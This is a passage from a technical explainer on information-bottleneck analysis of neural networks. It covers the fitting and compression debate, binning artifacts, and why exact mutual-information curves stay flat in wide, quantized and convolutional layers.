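# Why exact information-bottleneck measurements go flat in wide and convolutional networks

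## The information plane and the claims of fitting and compression

Information-bottleneck analysis is a method for studying how a neural network trains. A network passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers to produce an answer, such as a class label. Each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. At intervals during training, researchers compute how many bits each layer's activations carry about the input and how many they carry about the correct label. In 2017, plots of these two quantities seemed to show that networks first fit their labels and then spend most of training discarding detail about the input. Within a year, other researchers had found networks that perform well without discarding this detail, and much of the argument since then has been about the measurement itself. When researchers obtained exact values for wide networks, they found that the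 values hardly changed during training.

### Entropy and mutual information

Write X for the input, Y for its label, and T for the representation, meaning the vector of activations that a layer produces for X. The entropy of T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

the average number of bits needed to say which value T took. Eight equally likely values need 3 bits, and a value that never changes needs none. The conditional entropy H(T|Y) is the number of bits still needed by someone who already knows the label. Mutual information is the saving: I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y). It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when T and Y are independent.

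A toy case makes this concrete. Take four equally likely inputs a, b, c and d, with a and b in one class and c and d in the other, so that H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. Five possible layers give these values:

| What the layer does | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four inputs apart | 2 | 1 |
| Merges a with b | 1.5 | 1 |
| Merges a with b, and c with d | 1 | 1 |
| Merges b with c | 1.5 | 0.5 |
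| Merges a with c, and b with d | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, T takes one value half the time and two other values a quarter of the time each, so H(T) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The first class determines T completely, while the second leaves one bit of uncertainty. Averaging over the classes gives H(T|Y) = 0.5 bits, so I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y) = 1 bit.

The middle column equals H(T). By definition, I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), and an ordinary trained network is deterministic: the same input always yields the same activations, so H(T|X) = 0. A deterministic layer can therefore lose information about a finite set of inputs only through collisions, where two different inputs give exactly the same activations. Two inputs whose activations differ only in the tenth decimal place count as fully distinct.

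### What a good representation should keep

Each layer computes its activations from the layer before it and from nothing else. The label, the input and the layers thus form a chain,

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L,

and a theorem called the data processing inequality applies to it. Information can only stay level or fall along the chain:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_L;Y), and H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_L).

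If a layer merges a with c, no later layer can pull them apart again.

Losing information is sometimes the aim. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the example of speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so one can compress the recording a great deal and still lose nothing about the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable: the words for speech recognition, the speaker's name for identification. Their objective is to choose the representation that minimises

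I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

The number β sets how much weight relevance gets against brevity. At β = 0 the best choice is to send every input to a single point, and as β grows the optimum keeps finer detail. With β = 2, the five layers in the table score 0, −0.5, −1, 0.5 and 1, so the layer that merges inputs by class scores highest. It keeps everything about the label and nothing else, which statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic.

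Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. They proposed plotting each layer as a point in the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical, and comparing it with the best achievable trade-off. They also argued that compression is necessary for generalization, meaning good performance on examples outside the training set. Their argument uses a sampling bound, under which an estimate of I(T;Y) from n examples can differ from the true value by an amount of order K/√n, where K is the effective number of values that T takes, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit about the input doubles K, so keeping the bound the same takes four times as many examples. Because this is a worst-case bound, it gives a reason to want compression but leaves open whether a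 network that keeps all the information about its input will generalize badly. The path that Tishby and Zaslavsky drew for the layers of a network was a hypothesis that they had not yet tested with measurements.

### Two phases in a small tanh network

The measurements came from Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their task, which later papers call SZT after its makers, has 12 binary inputs and two classes of about equal size. There are only 4,096 inputs, so one can run all of them through the network and count the results. The main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens near −1 and 1. It was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

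To compute the two information values, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and replaced each activation with the number of its interval. This rounding, called binning, was done after the network had computed its activations and was used only for the measurement. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and averaged the paths.

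The paths bent as training moved from one phase to the next. In the fitting phase, which lasted for the first few hundred passes through the data (epochs), I(T;Y) rose quickly in the layers. In the compression phase, which lasted for the remaining thousands of epochs, I(X;T) slowly fell, although the training objective did not require it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training method. At around epoch 350, the average weight update became small compared with its batch-to-batch fluctuations. They argued that the weights then drifted at random among solutions that fit the data, which lowered I(X;T). They believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, but noted that the two phases still needed checking on larger problems.

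Two results in the same paper do not fit the simple story well. When the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label. In the versions with four or more hidden layers, the first hidden layer, which was the widest in the network at 12 units, had a flat curve. It stayed in the upper right corner of the plane and lost no information about X or Y.

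### The answer with ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues (2018) reproduced the two phases with the original code, then changed the activation function to ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 equal bins between the lowest and highest activation seen during training. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers, where I(X;T) only rose.

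They explained the difference with a single neuron. It multiplies an input drawn from a standard normal distribution by a weight and applies tanh, and the output is sorted into one of 30 bins. The two end bins hold all outputs beyond about ±0.93, which occur when the product of input and weight is beyond about ±1.7. About 9% of inputs land in an end bin at a weight of 1, and about 87% at a weight of 10. Weights grow during training, so the binned outputs first spread over more bins and later concentrate in the two end bins. Their entropy therefore rises and then falls towards 1 bit. The neuron still gives a different output for every input, so the measured loss of information comes from the spacing of the bins. A ReLU neuron has no upper end bin to collect large outputs, so its measured information keeps growing with the weight.

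Saxe and colleagues also challenged the other two claims. When they trained the networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole data set at every step and so has no random fluctuation, the tanh networks still compressed. On generalization, they found that a tanh network trained on 30% of the inputs compressed despite modest overfitting. Networks with purely linear layers showed no compression, though some generalized well and others overfitted badly. For the linear networks, I(X;T) is infinite unless noise is added, so they had to assume some when computing it, and those curves therefore also depend on a measuring choice. The tanh result is harder to dismiss because it used the same binning that had originally produced the compression phase.

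In another experiment, they gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell during training, as the bottleneck principle predicts. But total I(X;T) showed no compression phase, because information about the useful inputs was growing at the same time.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who wrote the 2017 paper, replied on the public review site OpenReview that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and offered a ReLU network that did show both phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. A third group then found compression using yet another estimator. By 2020 the literature was split. A table in Geiger (2020), *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural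 Network Classifiers*, has twenty entries, of which six saw compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results.

### How the bins shape the curve

Binning each unit's activation into m intervals divides the space of a layer with d units into m^d cells, so the binned entropy can be at most d·log₂ m bits. This limit seldom fully explains the measured entropy. For example, a layer of three units with 30 bins per unit has 27,000 cells, more than enough for each of 4,096 inputs to occupy its own. Its binned entropy falls during training because the activations concentrate in a few of those cells.

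Geiger illustrates the effect with 512 data points in four classes, drawn as tight clusters on a plane. If each cluster fits inside one cell and no two share a cell, the binned I(X;T) is 2 bits. For the same points, it is 9 bits if the cells are small enough that every point has its own, and zero if one cell is large enough to hold them all.

The same thing happens with the 2017 network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) plots its binned I(X;T) at several bin sizes, and the curves differ greatly. With the finest bins, 0.0001 wide, all hidden layers stayed near 12 bits, the most that 4,096 inputs allow, for almost all of training. Saxe and colleagues used the same tanh network but placed the bin edges closer together near −1 and 1, and compression disappeared from most layers. Lorenzen and colleagues measured tanh and ReLU networks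 with 30, 100 and 256 bins. More bins gave higher values throughout, and 30 bins gave the impossible result that label information in the ReLU network rose from one layer to a later one.

The data processing inequality forbids a rise in information about the input from one layer to the next, but it applies to the activations before binning. The next layer receives these unrounded activations, so it can use distinctions that the binning erased. Geiger cites a network in which, throughout training, a layer of 12 units had more binned information about the input than the two-unit layer that fed it.

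Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) argue in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that for a deterministic tanh network on a finite data set, there is nothing to estimate because the true I(X;T) is a known constant. On this view, the 2017 and 2018 papers both plotted a property of the network as measured with a particular set of bins. That property may be worth plotting, since crowded activations are a real feature of a trained network, but it is not the I(X;T) named on the axis. Two papers that use different bins can therefore report different results about compression without contradicting each other. Geiger explains some of the apparent conflicts this way, including one about ReLU networks. A study that rescaled its measuring noise at every epoch to match the largest activation in the layer found late compression in these networks, where a fixed noise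 level had shown none.

The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still warn that finite values in an information plane generally depend on an added choice such as binning or noise. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier analyses as unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists.

### Moving the rounding into the network

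Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the matter by measuring the information exactly instead of estimating it. In principle, one can count activations directly because computers already round them to discrete values, at most 2³² for a standard 32-bit number. But that rounding is so fine that it would map almost no inputs to the same value. They therefore used quantized networks, which engineers had developed to save memory and time on small devices. In such a network, each activation takes one of only 2^k values, for some small k, and the next layer receives the rounded number.

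Quantizing the activations changes what the measurement means, although Lorenzen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that it only moves the binning to another place. When a quantized layer rounds two inputs to the same activations, the difference between them is lost to the rest of the network, and the data processing inequality holds exactly. They rounded the activations in every forward pass during training, so the weights adapted to the coarser numbers. Rounding a finished network would have amounted to ordinary binning. The 4,096 inputs in the SZT data are all the possible inputs, so there is no sampling error, and any rise or fall in H(T) would have to come from the network.

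## Why mutual information reaches a ceiling in wide layers

When the network itself rounds its activations, I(X;T) is finite and can be computed exactly, but it may still be uninformative. In a layer with many units, nearly every input in a data set gets its own pattern of activations, both before and after training. A layer that keeps N inputs distinct has an entropy of exactly log₂ N bits, whatever else it does to them. Most of this follows from the definition of entropy, without training a network.

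### Infinite information for continuous inputs

An input that varies continuously, such as a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, carries infinitely many bits. Rounding that number to steps of 1/2 leaves 1 bit, steps of 1/4 leave 2 bits, and steps of 1/1,024 leave 10 bits, with each halving of the step adding one more. In a network without rounding, a tanh unit that receives the exact number changes the spacing between values but merges none of them, so I(X;T) is also infinite.

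Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for whole networks. They showed that I(X;T) = ∞ in every layer for almost every choice of weights (the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights). The theorem requires at least part of the input's distribution to have a continuous density on a closed and bounded region. It also requires an activation function that either has a continuous and strictly positive slope, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors, as leaky ReLU does (it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero).

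The proof follows the rounding argument. As the grid used to round a layer's activations becomes finer, the entropy of the rounded activations grows at a rate proportional to their information dimension, which is 1 for the single number above. Amjad and Geiger showed that a layer's information dimension is at least the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, counting the input as a layer. If that narrowest layer has two units, each halving of the grid eventually adds at least about 2 bits. Even a bottleneck of one unit passes on infinitely many bits. Saxe and colleagues had already noted that the information is infinite for layers whose activations have a continuous distribution. The theorem also covers layers with more units than the input, whose activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and so have no density in the full space.

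The theorem doesn't cover plain ReLU or step functions, because they can map a whole region of inputs to a single point. With some weights, a ReLU layer has only finitely many outputs, so its mutual information is finite.

Amjad and Geiger conclude that when the true value is infinite, a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the data set more than the network. Randomness in the network does not always make the value finite. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) proves that with dropout, a training method that switches off random units, I(X;T) is still infinite, or zero if the switching almost surely cuts every path through the network. The infinite value arises because dropout has some probability of switching off no units, and that case alone contributes an infinite amount. Dropout with continuously varying noise does give finite values for ReLU networks, and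 *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) extends this result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes these infinities as technical artifacts of deterministic maps between continuous variables. This is a fair judgment of their usefulness, but infinity is the correct value for the idealized network. In practice, the information is finite because computers store numbers with finitely many digits and data sets contain finitely many inputs, either of which would be enough.

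### What a collision costs

Suppose a data set has N distinct inputs, each with probability 1/N. A deterministic layer sorts them into groups, where the inputs in a group share exactly the same activations. If the groups have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, each value of T has probability nⱼ/N, and

H(T) = −Σ (nⱼ/N) log₂(nⱼ/N) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ nⱼ log₂ nⱼ.

The first term is the ceiling, and the second is the loss from collisions. A group of one adds nothing to the loss, since log₂ 1 = 0. For the 70,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST data set, the ceiling is 16.1 bits. The entries below were calculated from the formula for this report, not measured.

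| How a layer groups 70,000 inputs | Loss, bits | I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0 | 16.10 |
| 1,000 pairs, the rest separate | 0.03 | 16.07 |
| One group of 700, the rest separate | 0.09 | 16.00 |
| 35,000 pairs | 1.00 | 15.10 |
| 700 groups of 100 | 6.64 | 9.45 |
| One group of 35,000, the rest separate | 7.55 | 8.55 |
| Ten groups of 7,000 | 12.77 | 3.32 |

The logarithm makes the curve insensitive to small mergers. Merging a thousand separate pairs of images lowers it by 0.03 bits, which would be invisible on a plot that runs from 0 to 16. Even if every image merges with one other, the curve drops by only one bit. For it to fall to log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, the value for a layer that keeps only the digit's class, the layer must merge images in groups of 7,000.

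Amjad and Geiger point out that I(X;T) on a data set can change only when two inputs start or stop having identical activations. Otherwise it stays constant, even if the weights change a lot and the layer draws its classes into tight clusters. Its gradient with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

In an unrounded tanh network, two different inputs almost never produce the same activations. They give a first-layer unit the same activation only if the unit's weights are exactly perpendicular to the difference between the inputs, and the weights that meet this condition form a flat slice of weight space with zero volume. MNIST has about 2.4 billion pairs of images, but the slices for all these pairs together still have zero volume, so a single unit with random weights gives every image a different activation. The same argument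 applies to the next layer. Goldfeld and colleagues state the general result that, for a discrete input and strictly increasing activation functions, I(X;T) equals the constant H(X) for all weights outside a set of zero volume.

Trained weights are not random draws, so the result does not strictly rule out training ending on one of the exceptions. Amjad and Geiger cite an experiment by Saxe and colleagues in which I(X;T) stayed at log₂ N throughout training.

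### How many patterns a layer can produce

As with bins, the number of possible patterns limits the entropy of a quantized layer. A layer of d units with k bits each has at most 2^(kd) patterns, so its entropy is at most kd bits. (Lorenzen and colleagues print the entropy bound as 2^(kd), which is the number of patterns; the bound in bits is its logarithm.) Two 8-bit units have 65,536 patterns, fewer than the 70,000 images, so some images must share a pattern. Three units have almost 17 million patterns, and ten have about 10²⁴, or some 17 billion billion for each image.

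A surplus of patterns does not guarantee that a layer reaches the ceiling. What matters is how often two inputs land on the same pattern. Let q be the probability that two randomly drawn inputs collide:

q = Σ p(t)².

A random sample of N inputs contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, of which on average a fraction q collide. A separate colliding pair costs 2/N bits, so the expected loss is about

N(N−1)/2 · q · 2/N = (N−1)q ≈ Nq bits.

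This first-order estimate counts every colliding pair separately, which overstates the loss from larger groups. For example, three inputs that share a pattern form three pairs, so the estimate gives a loss of 6/N bits, but the true loss is 3 log₂ 3 / N, or about 4.8/N. The estimate is therefore also an upper bound on the average loss. This derivation and the numbers that follow from it are original to this account. The quantity −log₂ q is the second-order Rényi entropy, which Amjad and Geiger use in the proof of their infinity theorem.

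The loss is negligible when q is much smaller than 1/N. For 70,000 images, it stays below 0.01 bits as long as fewer than about one pair in seven million collides. Wide layers easily meet this condition. Suppose that two random images produce the same value in any one unit with probability 1/4, independently of the other units. This is a high probability for an 8-bit unit, since it would be 1/256 if the unit used all its values equally. Then q = (1/4)^d. The loss is at most 0.07 bits for ten units and less than a ten-millionth of a bit for twenty.

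Units in a trained network are correlated, so the true q will be larger than this product, and the width alone does not determine it. But adding a unit cannot raise q, and it lowers q if the unit distinguishes some pairs.

The calculation also shows that a flat curve means different things on the two datasets. On the SZT data, a layer at 12 bits distinguishes every possible input. On MNIST, a layer at 16.1 bits distinguishes every image in the dataset, but those images are only a sample, and the layer's entropy over all the digits that people might write could be far higher. The MNIST ceiling would be 13.3 bits for 10,000 images, and it rises by one bit whenever the number of images doubles, even if the network stays the same. According to *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, estimates from small samples of binary activations level off at log₂ N for this reason.

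### Why fitting disappears too

The vertical axis of the information plane has a ceiling of its own. If a layer is injective on the data, its activations identify the input, and the input identifies the label. Nothing about the label remains uncertain, so H(Y|T) = 0 and

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) = H(Y),

provided that each distinct input has one label. For ten equally common classes this is 3.3 bits.

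The argument does not depend on training. It holds for random weights, so the layer has all its label information before the first update, and that information cannot rise in a fitting phase. It also holds for shuffled labels. Shuffling leaves the number of images with each label unchanged, so H(Y) stays the same, and the activations still identify each image and therefore its assigned label. The values on both axes are therefore the same whether the network has learned to recognise digits, memorised shuffled labels, or learned nothing.

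In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein proved that networks with random Gaussian weights approximately preserve the distances between data points, though they treat points from the same class somewhat differently. Inputs that start well apart therefore tend to stay well apart, and moderate rounding does not necessarily merge them.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained quantized networks on the SZT inputs with shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs before switching to the correct ones. During the shuffled stage, the hidden layers gained information about the true labels, most clearly with ReLU, although accuracy did not improve. The layers had become better at distinguishing inputs, which raises I(T;Y) even when the network has not learned to predict the labels.

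Collisions do not easily lower I(T;Y) either. Merging two images of the same class loses no label information. If the classes differ, one bit of uncertainty remains about each image's label, which lowers I(T;Y) by 2/N bits. A thousand such pairs in MNIST would lower it by 0.03 bits. The loss of label information can never exceed the loss of input information, since the label is a function of the input.

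A layer can also hold the full label information in a form that the rest of the network cannot use. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks that classify inputs from four separate regions, with the label alternating from one region to the next. Both networks have the same I(X;T) and the full 1 bit of I(T;Y) at their output. Thresholding the outputs at one half preserves the whole bit in the first network but none of it in the second. Mutual information does not change when the values of T are relabeled, so it can be the same whether the classes are interleaved or can be separated by a threshold.

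Unlike a wide hidden layer, the network's final answer can take at most ten values, one per class. If the network always guesses the same digit, its answer carries zero bits about the label. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, if a classifier is right 95% of the time on ten equally common classes, its answer must carry at least 2.9 bits about the label. Fitting must therefore show up in measurements of the final answer, even when every hidden layer has been at 3.3 bits from the start.

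### One late layer fixes all the earlier ones

The data processing inequality spreads the ceiling backwards through the network. Suppose layer ℓ reaches log₂ N bits. Then

log₂ N = H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_ℓ) = log₂ N,

and every term in between must equal log₂ N. The same holds approximately. If the last hidden layer lies 0.05 bits below the ceiling, all the layers before it lie within 0.05 bits of the ceiling too, and on an ordinary plot their curves fall on top of one another.

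A narrow layer limits the entropy of every later layer to at most its own, however wide those layers are. If two neighbouring layers have equal mutual information with the input, the second only renames the patterns of the first, one-to-one. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* uses this to identify a layer that may be redundant. Such a layer could still be useful, because moving interleaved classes apart is also a one-to-one renaming.

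### How ReLU, pooling and convolution lose information

Most modern networks contain operations that can map different inputs to the same output even without rounding. The main one is ReLU, which sends every negative number to zero. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) works out when a ReLU layer separates every pair of inputs. With n input coordinates, the layer needs at least 2n outputs. This is because, leaving aside units that are exactly at zero, the units that are active for an input x are inactive for −x. With fewer than 2n units, either x or −x must have fewer than n active units, and moving that input slightly in some direction changes no output.

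With well-chosen weights, 2n outputs are enough for n inputs. For example, a layer that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) preserves x, since subtracting the second from the first recovers it. Random weights need more outputs. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proved that for independent Gaussian weights and no biases, the probability that the layer gives every two distinct inputs different outputs jumps from zero to one at a fixed ratio of outputs to inputs as the layer grows. The ratio is at least 4 and below 7, and numerical work puts it near 6.698. A typical input activates half the units, so roughly 2n units would be enough for that input. The layer needs the extra width for the input that activates the fewest units.

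By this standard, few practical layers are injective. A random layer that reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would need about 5,250 units. But the standard requires a layer to separate every pair of points in a 784-dimensional space, while an information plane involves only the images in the data set. Puthawala and colleagues note that a layer can fail on the whole space and still be injective on part of it. For instance, ReLU applied directly to its input merges many points, but it leaves points whose coordinates are all positive unchanged.

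For a finite data set and an unrounded, fully connected layer, the condition is much weaker. Consider two different images and one unit with random weights. If the unit is active for only one image, its outputs differ. If it is active for both, its outputs differ with probability 1. So the layer gives both images the same output only if every unit is inactive for both. With symmetric random weights and no biases, all units in a ten-unit layer are inactive for a given image with probability 1/1,024. That is about 68 images in 70,000, and merging them into one group lowers the mutual information by about 0.006 bits. With a hundred units, the probability is about 10⁻³⁰.

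Training can change these odds. In experiments by Lorenzen and colleagues, a ReLU network occasionally got stuck with a layer that output zero for every input and so had zero entropy, and they repeated those runs. Geiger suggests that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may lower measured information in ReLU networks by making many units inactive. Rounding adds to the effect, because zeros agree exactly. If each unit is inactive for 90% of images, two images agree on that unit at least 81% of the time. In a layer of ten such units, assuming independence, about one pair of images in eight would agree on every unit, and the information loss would be large. In a layer of a hundred, about 7 pairs in 10 billion would agree, and the loss would be about 0.00005 bits, leaving measured information at its ceiling.

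Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image. These filters can discard information. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives the same output when the whole image becomes uniformly brighter, except perhaps at the border. Puthawala and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a convolutional ReLU layer to give different inputs different outputs, and one can check it on a small patch instead of the whole image. It requires at least twice as many shifted copies of the filters as there are values in the patch. A layer that fails this condition may still give every input in a data set a different output. With two 3-by-3 filters, changing one interior pixel alters the input to 18 units. The change disappears only if all 18 give the same output as before, for example because they are inactive both times.

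Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block. The blocks (1, 3, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 2) both become 3, so pooling discards most of the numbers and can give many different inputs the same output. Yet pooling a 28-by-28 map in blocks of four still leaves 196 numbers. At 8 bits each, they can hold up to 1,568 bits, far more than the ceiling of 16.1 bits. Two images have the same output only if their pooled values agree, after rounding, at all 196 positions in every channel. Images of the same digit differ in slant, thickness and position, and a single difference that survives pooling and rounding is enough to give them different outputs.

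Normalization, which rescales activations to steady training, can lose information too. Puthawala and colleagues distinguish types of normalization by where the scale comes from. Batch normalization in a trained network uses fixed averages from training, so it is a one-to-one rescaling. Layer normalization uses the mean and spread of each input's own activations, so two inputs whose activations differ only in overall level or scale come out the same. On a finite data set, layer normalization loses information only if the activations of two images differ in exactly this way.

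The mutual information curve can therefore stay flat even when a layer loses detail. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct patches of a convolutional layer's input from its output. They found that ReLU and a reduction in the number of channels both limit the reconstruction. The share of variance that the decoder recovers can be low even when no two whole images produce the same output. Identifying an image takes far less information than reconstructing it, since 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 70,000.

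### Why the output layer still moves

The output layer of a classifier usually applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers serve as the class probabilities. Because the last probability follows from the others, Lorenzen and colleagues count 2^(k(d−1)) effective patterns for d outputs of k bits each. For ten 8-bit outputs, that is still about 5 × 10²¹, so a shortage of possible patterns does not explain why this layer behaves differently.

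Training concentrates the outputs on very few of those patterns. The usual training objective rewards a higher probability for the correct class even when the answer is already right, so the gap between the winning score and the others keeps growing. With 8 bits between 0 and 1, the steps are 1/255 wide, so a top probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1 and the others round to 0. With ten classes, this happens when the winning score leads each of the others by about 8.4. Images that pass this threshold for the same class have identical outputs, however different their activations were one layer earlier.

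The collision formula shows how far the curve then falls. If the network is confident and correct on half the images of each digit, and the rest remain separate, the output holds 10.2 bits. At 90% it holds 4.7 bits, and at 100% it holds 3.3. By these figures, again original arithmetic, the output compresses by almost 13 bits without losing any information about the label, because only images of the same class merge. Geiger likewise attributes compression in binned softmax layers to growing confidence, which leaves fewer possible patterns. The same explanation accounts for the only visible change in the wide and convolutional networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, whose output layers compressed while the hidden layers stayed almost flat.

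Even when every unit of a wide tanh layer saturates near −1 or 1, the layer can still form a huge number of patterns, about 10³⁰ for a hundred units. Softmax outputs, by contrast, must sum to 1, so a confident output has one unit near 1 and all the others near 0. This leaves only as many patterns as there are units, whether the layer has ten units or a thousand.

The fall also depends on rounding. In exact arithmetic, two different sets of scores give the same softmax output only if they differ by a constant added to every score, so growing confidence does not make distinct outputs identical. 32-bit floating-point numbers come close to exact arithmetic because they store very small values with high relative precision. For example, they keep probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.000002 distinct, while an 8-bit scale rounds both to zero.

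## Quantized networks on synthetic data and MNIST: where exact curves move and where they stay flat

Lorenzen and colleagues made exact measurements on the SZT network, with tanh and with ReLU, and on five small networks that classify MNIST digits. In the main experiments, every activation took one of 256 values. On the SZT data, which curves moved depended on the activation function. On MNIST, where all hidden layers used ReLU, the width of the narrowest layer mattered most. Several curves moved when that layer had two units, but hardly any moved except the output layer's when it had ten or more.

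### How quantization-aware training rounds activations

The networks learned through a method called quantization-aware training, which Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) presented in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* as a way to run image classifiers on phones. In the version that Lorenzen and colleagues describe, each training step goes as follows:

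1. A layer computes its activations with ordinary floating-point numbers.
2. The program keeps track of the smallest activation a and the largest activation b that the layer produces during the epoch.
3. It replaces each activation with the nearest of 2^k evenly spaced values between a and b.
4. The next layer receives only the rounded values, and the same steps repeat up to the output.
5. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, ignores the rounding.

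With n = 2^k levels, the spacing is s = (b − a)/(n − 1), and an activation r between a and b becomes

a + s · round((r − a)/s).

Suppose a ReLU layer's activations run from 0 to 6. With 8 bits, the spacing is 6/255, or about 0.024, so 2.500 and 2.505 both become 2.494. With 4 bits, the spacing is 0.4, and everything between 2.2 and 2.6 becomes 2.4. Positive activations below about 0.012 with 8 bits, or below 0.2 with 4 bits, round to zero, so a quantized ReLU unit outputs zero for slightly more inputs than an ordinary one.

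The backward pass ignores the rounding because the exact gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the weights would never change. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*. It treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, except for values outside the range, whose gradient it sets to zero. The program also stores the weights in full precision during training, since many updates are smaller than one rounding step and would otherwise be lost.

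All units in a layer share the range from a to b, so a unit whose activations span only a tenth of it can use about 26 of the 256 levels. The range also changes as the network trains. If every activation in a ReLU layer doubles, the spacing between levels doubles too, and each input keeps its pattern. This removes an effect that raised the binned ReLU curves of Saxe and colleagues, where growing weights increased the measured values. The entropy of a quantized ReLU layer rises only if inputs that shared a pattern start to produce different ones.

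Binning the activations of a finished network can use the same arithmetic as quantization, but a collision then has different consequences. Suppose two inputs from different classes have activations that differ in only one unit, where the values are 2.500 and 2.505. If a researcher bins these values after training, they count as a collision in the measurement, but the network may still classify both inputs correctly. In the quantized network, the same collision gives both inputs the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong, and the resulting error can move the activations apart in later training steps.

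A quantized network's accuracy therefore shows whether its rounding is too coarse for the task, a check that isn't available for the width of the bins in an unrounded network. Jacob and colleagues found that rounding only after training works well enough for large models but significantly lowers the accuracy of small ones, and the SZT network is very small.

### The SZT network at 8 bits

The network has the same layer widths as in the earlier studies, 12-10-7-5-4-3-2. Saxe and colleagues plotted six curves for it, which is consistent with 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, and a softmax output of 2 units. Lorenzen and colleagues trained it for 8,000 epochs on 80% of the inputs, in batches of 256, and computed the information over all 4,096 inputs. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They averaged the curves over 50 runs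 and repeated any run whose accuracy stayed below 55%.

The task allows a lot of compression. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby built it from 12 points on a sphere, with a labelling rule that does not change when the sphere rotates. The 4,096 inputs therefore fall into 64 groups, and the inputs within a group differ only by a rotation. A layer that kept only the group would hold at most 6 bits, and one that kept only the class would hold 1 bit. A layer at 12 bits distinguishes every input, so at least 6 of its bits are irrelevant to the label.

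At 8 bits per unit, every hidden layer has the capacity to do this. The narrowest, with three units, can hold up to 24 bits. The output layer cannot. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so it has only about 256 patterns for 4,096 inputs and can hold at most 8 bits, even before training. The measured curves were as follows:

| Layer | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers before the last | Almost constant, at or near the ceiling | Fitting, with little or no compression |
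| Last hidden layer | Fitting, interrupted by a small compression, then a compression phase | Fitting, with a slight further rise in I(X;T) after about epoch 1,800 |
| Output layer | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |

In the tanh network, only the last two layers had curves that moved noticeably. The earlier hidden layers gave nearly every input its own pattern from the start. The data set contains every possible input, so the flatness is a property of these layers and a larger sample could not change it. This limits the abstract's claim of a fitting phase in all layers, because the curves for the earlier tanh layers had almost no room to rise.

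The ReLU network started with more collisions because it produced many exact zeros, and the mutual information stayed below its upper bound in every layer. During training, fewer inputs collided and the curves rose, with no compression phase in any hidden layer.

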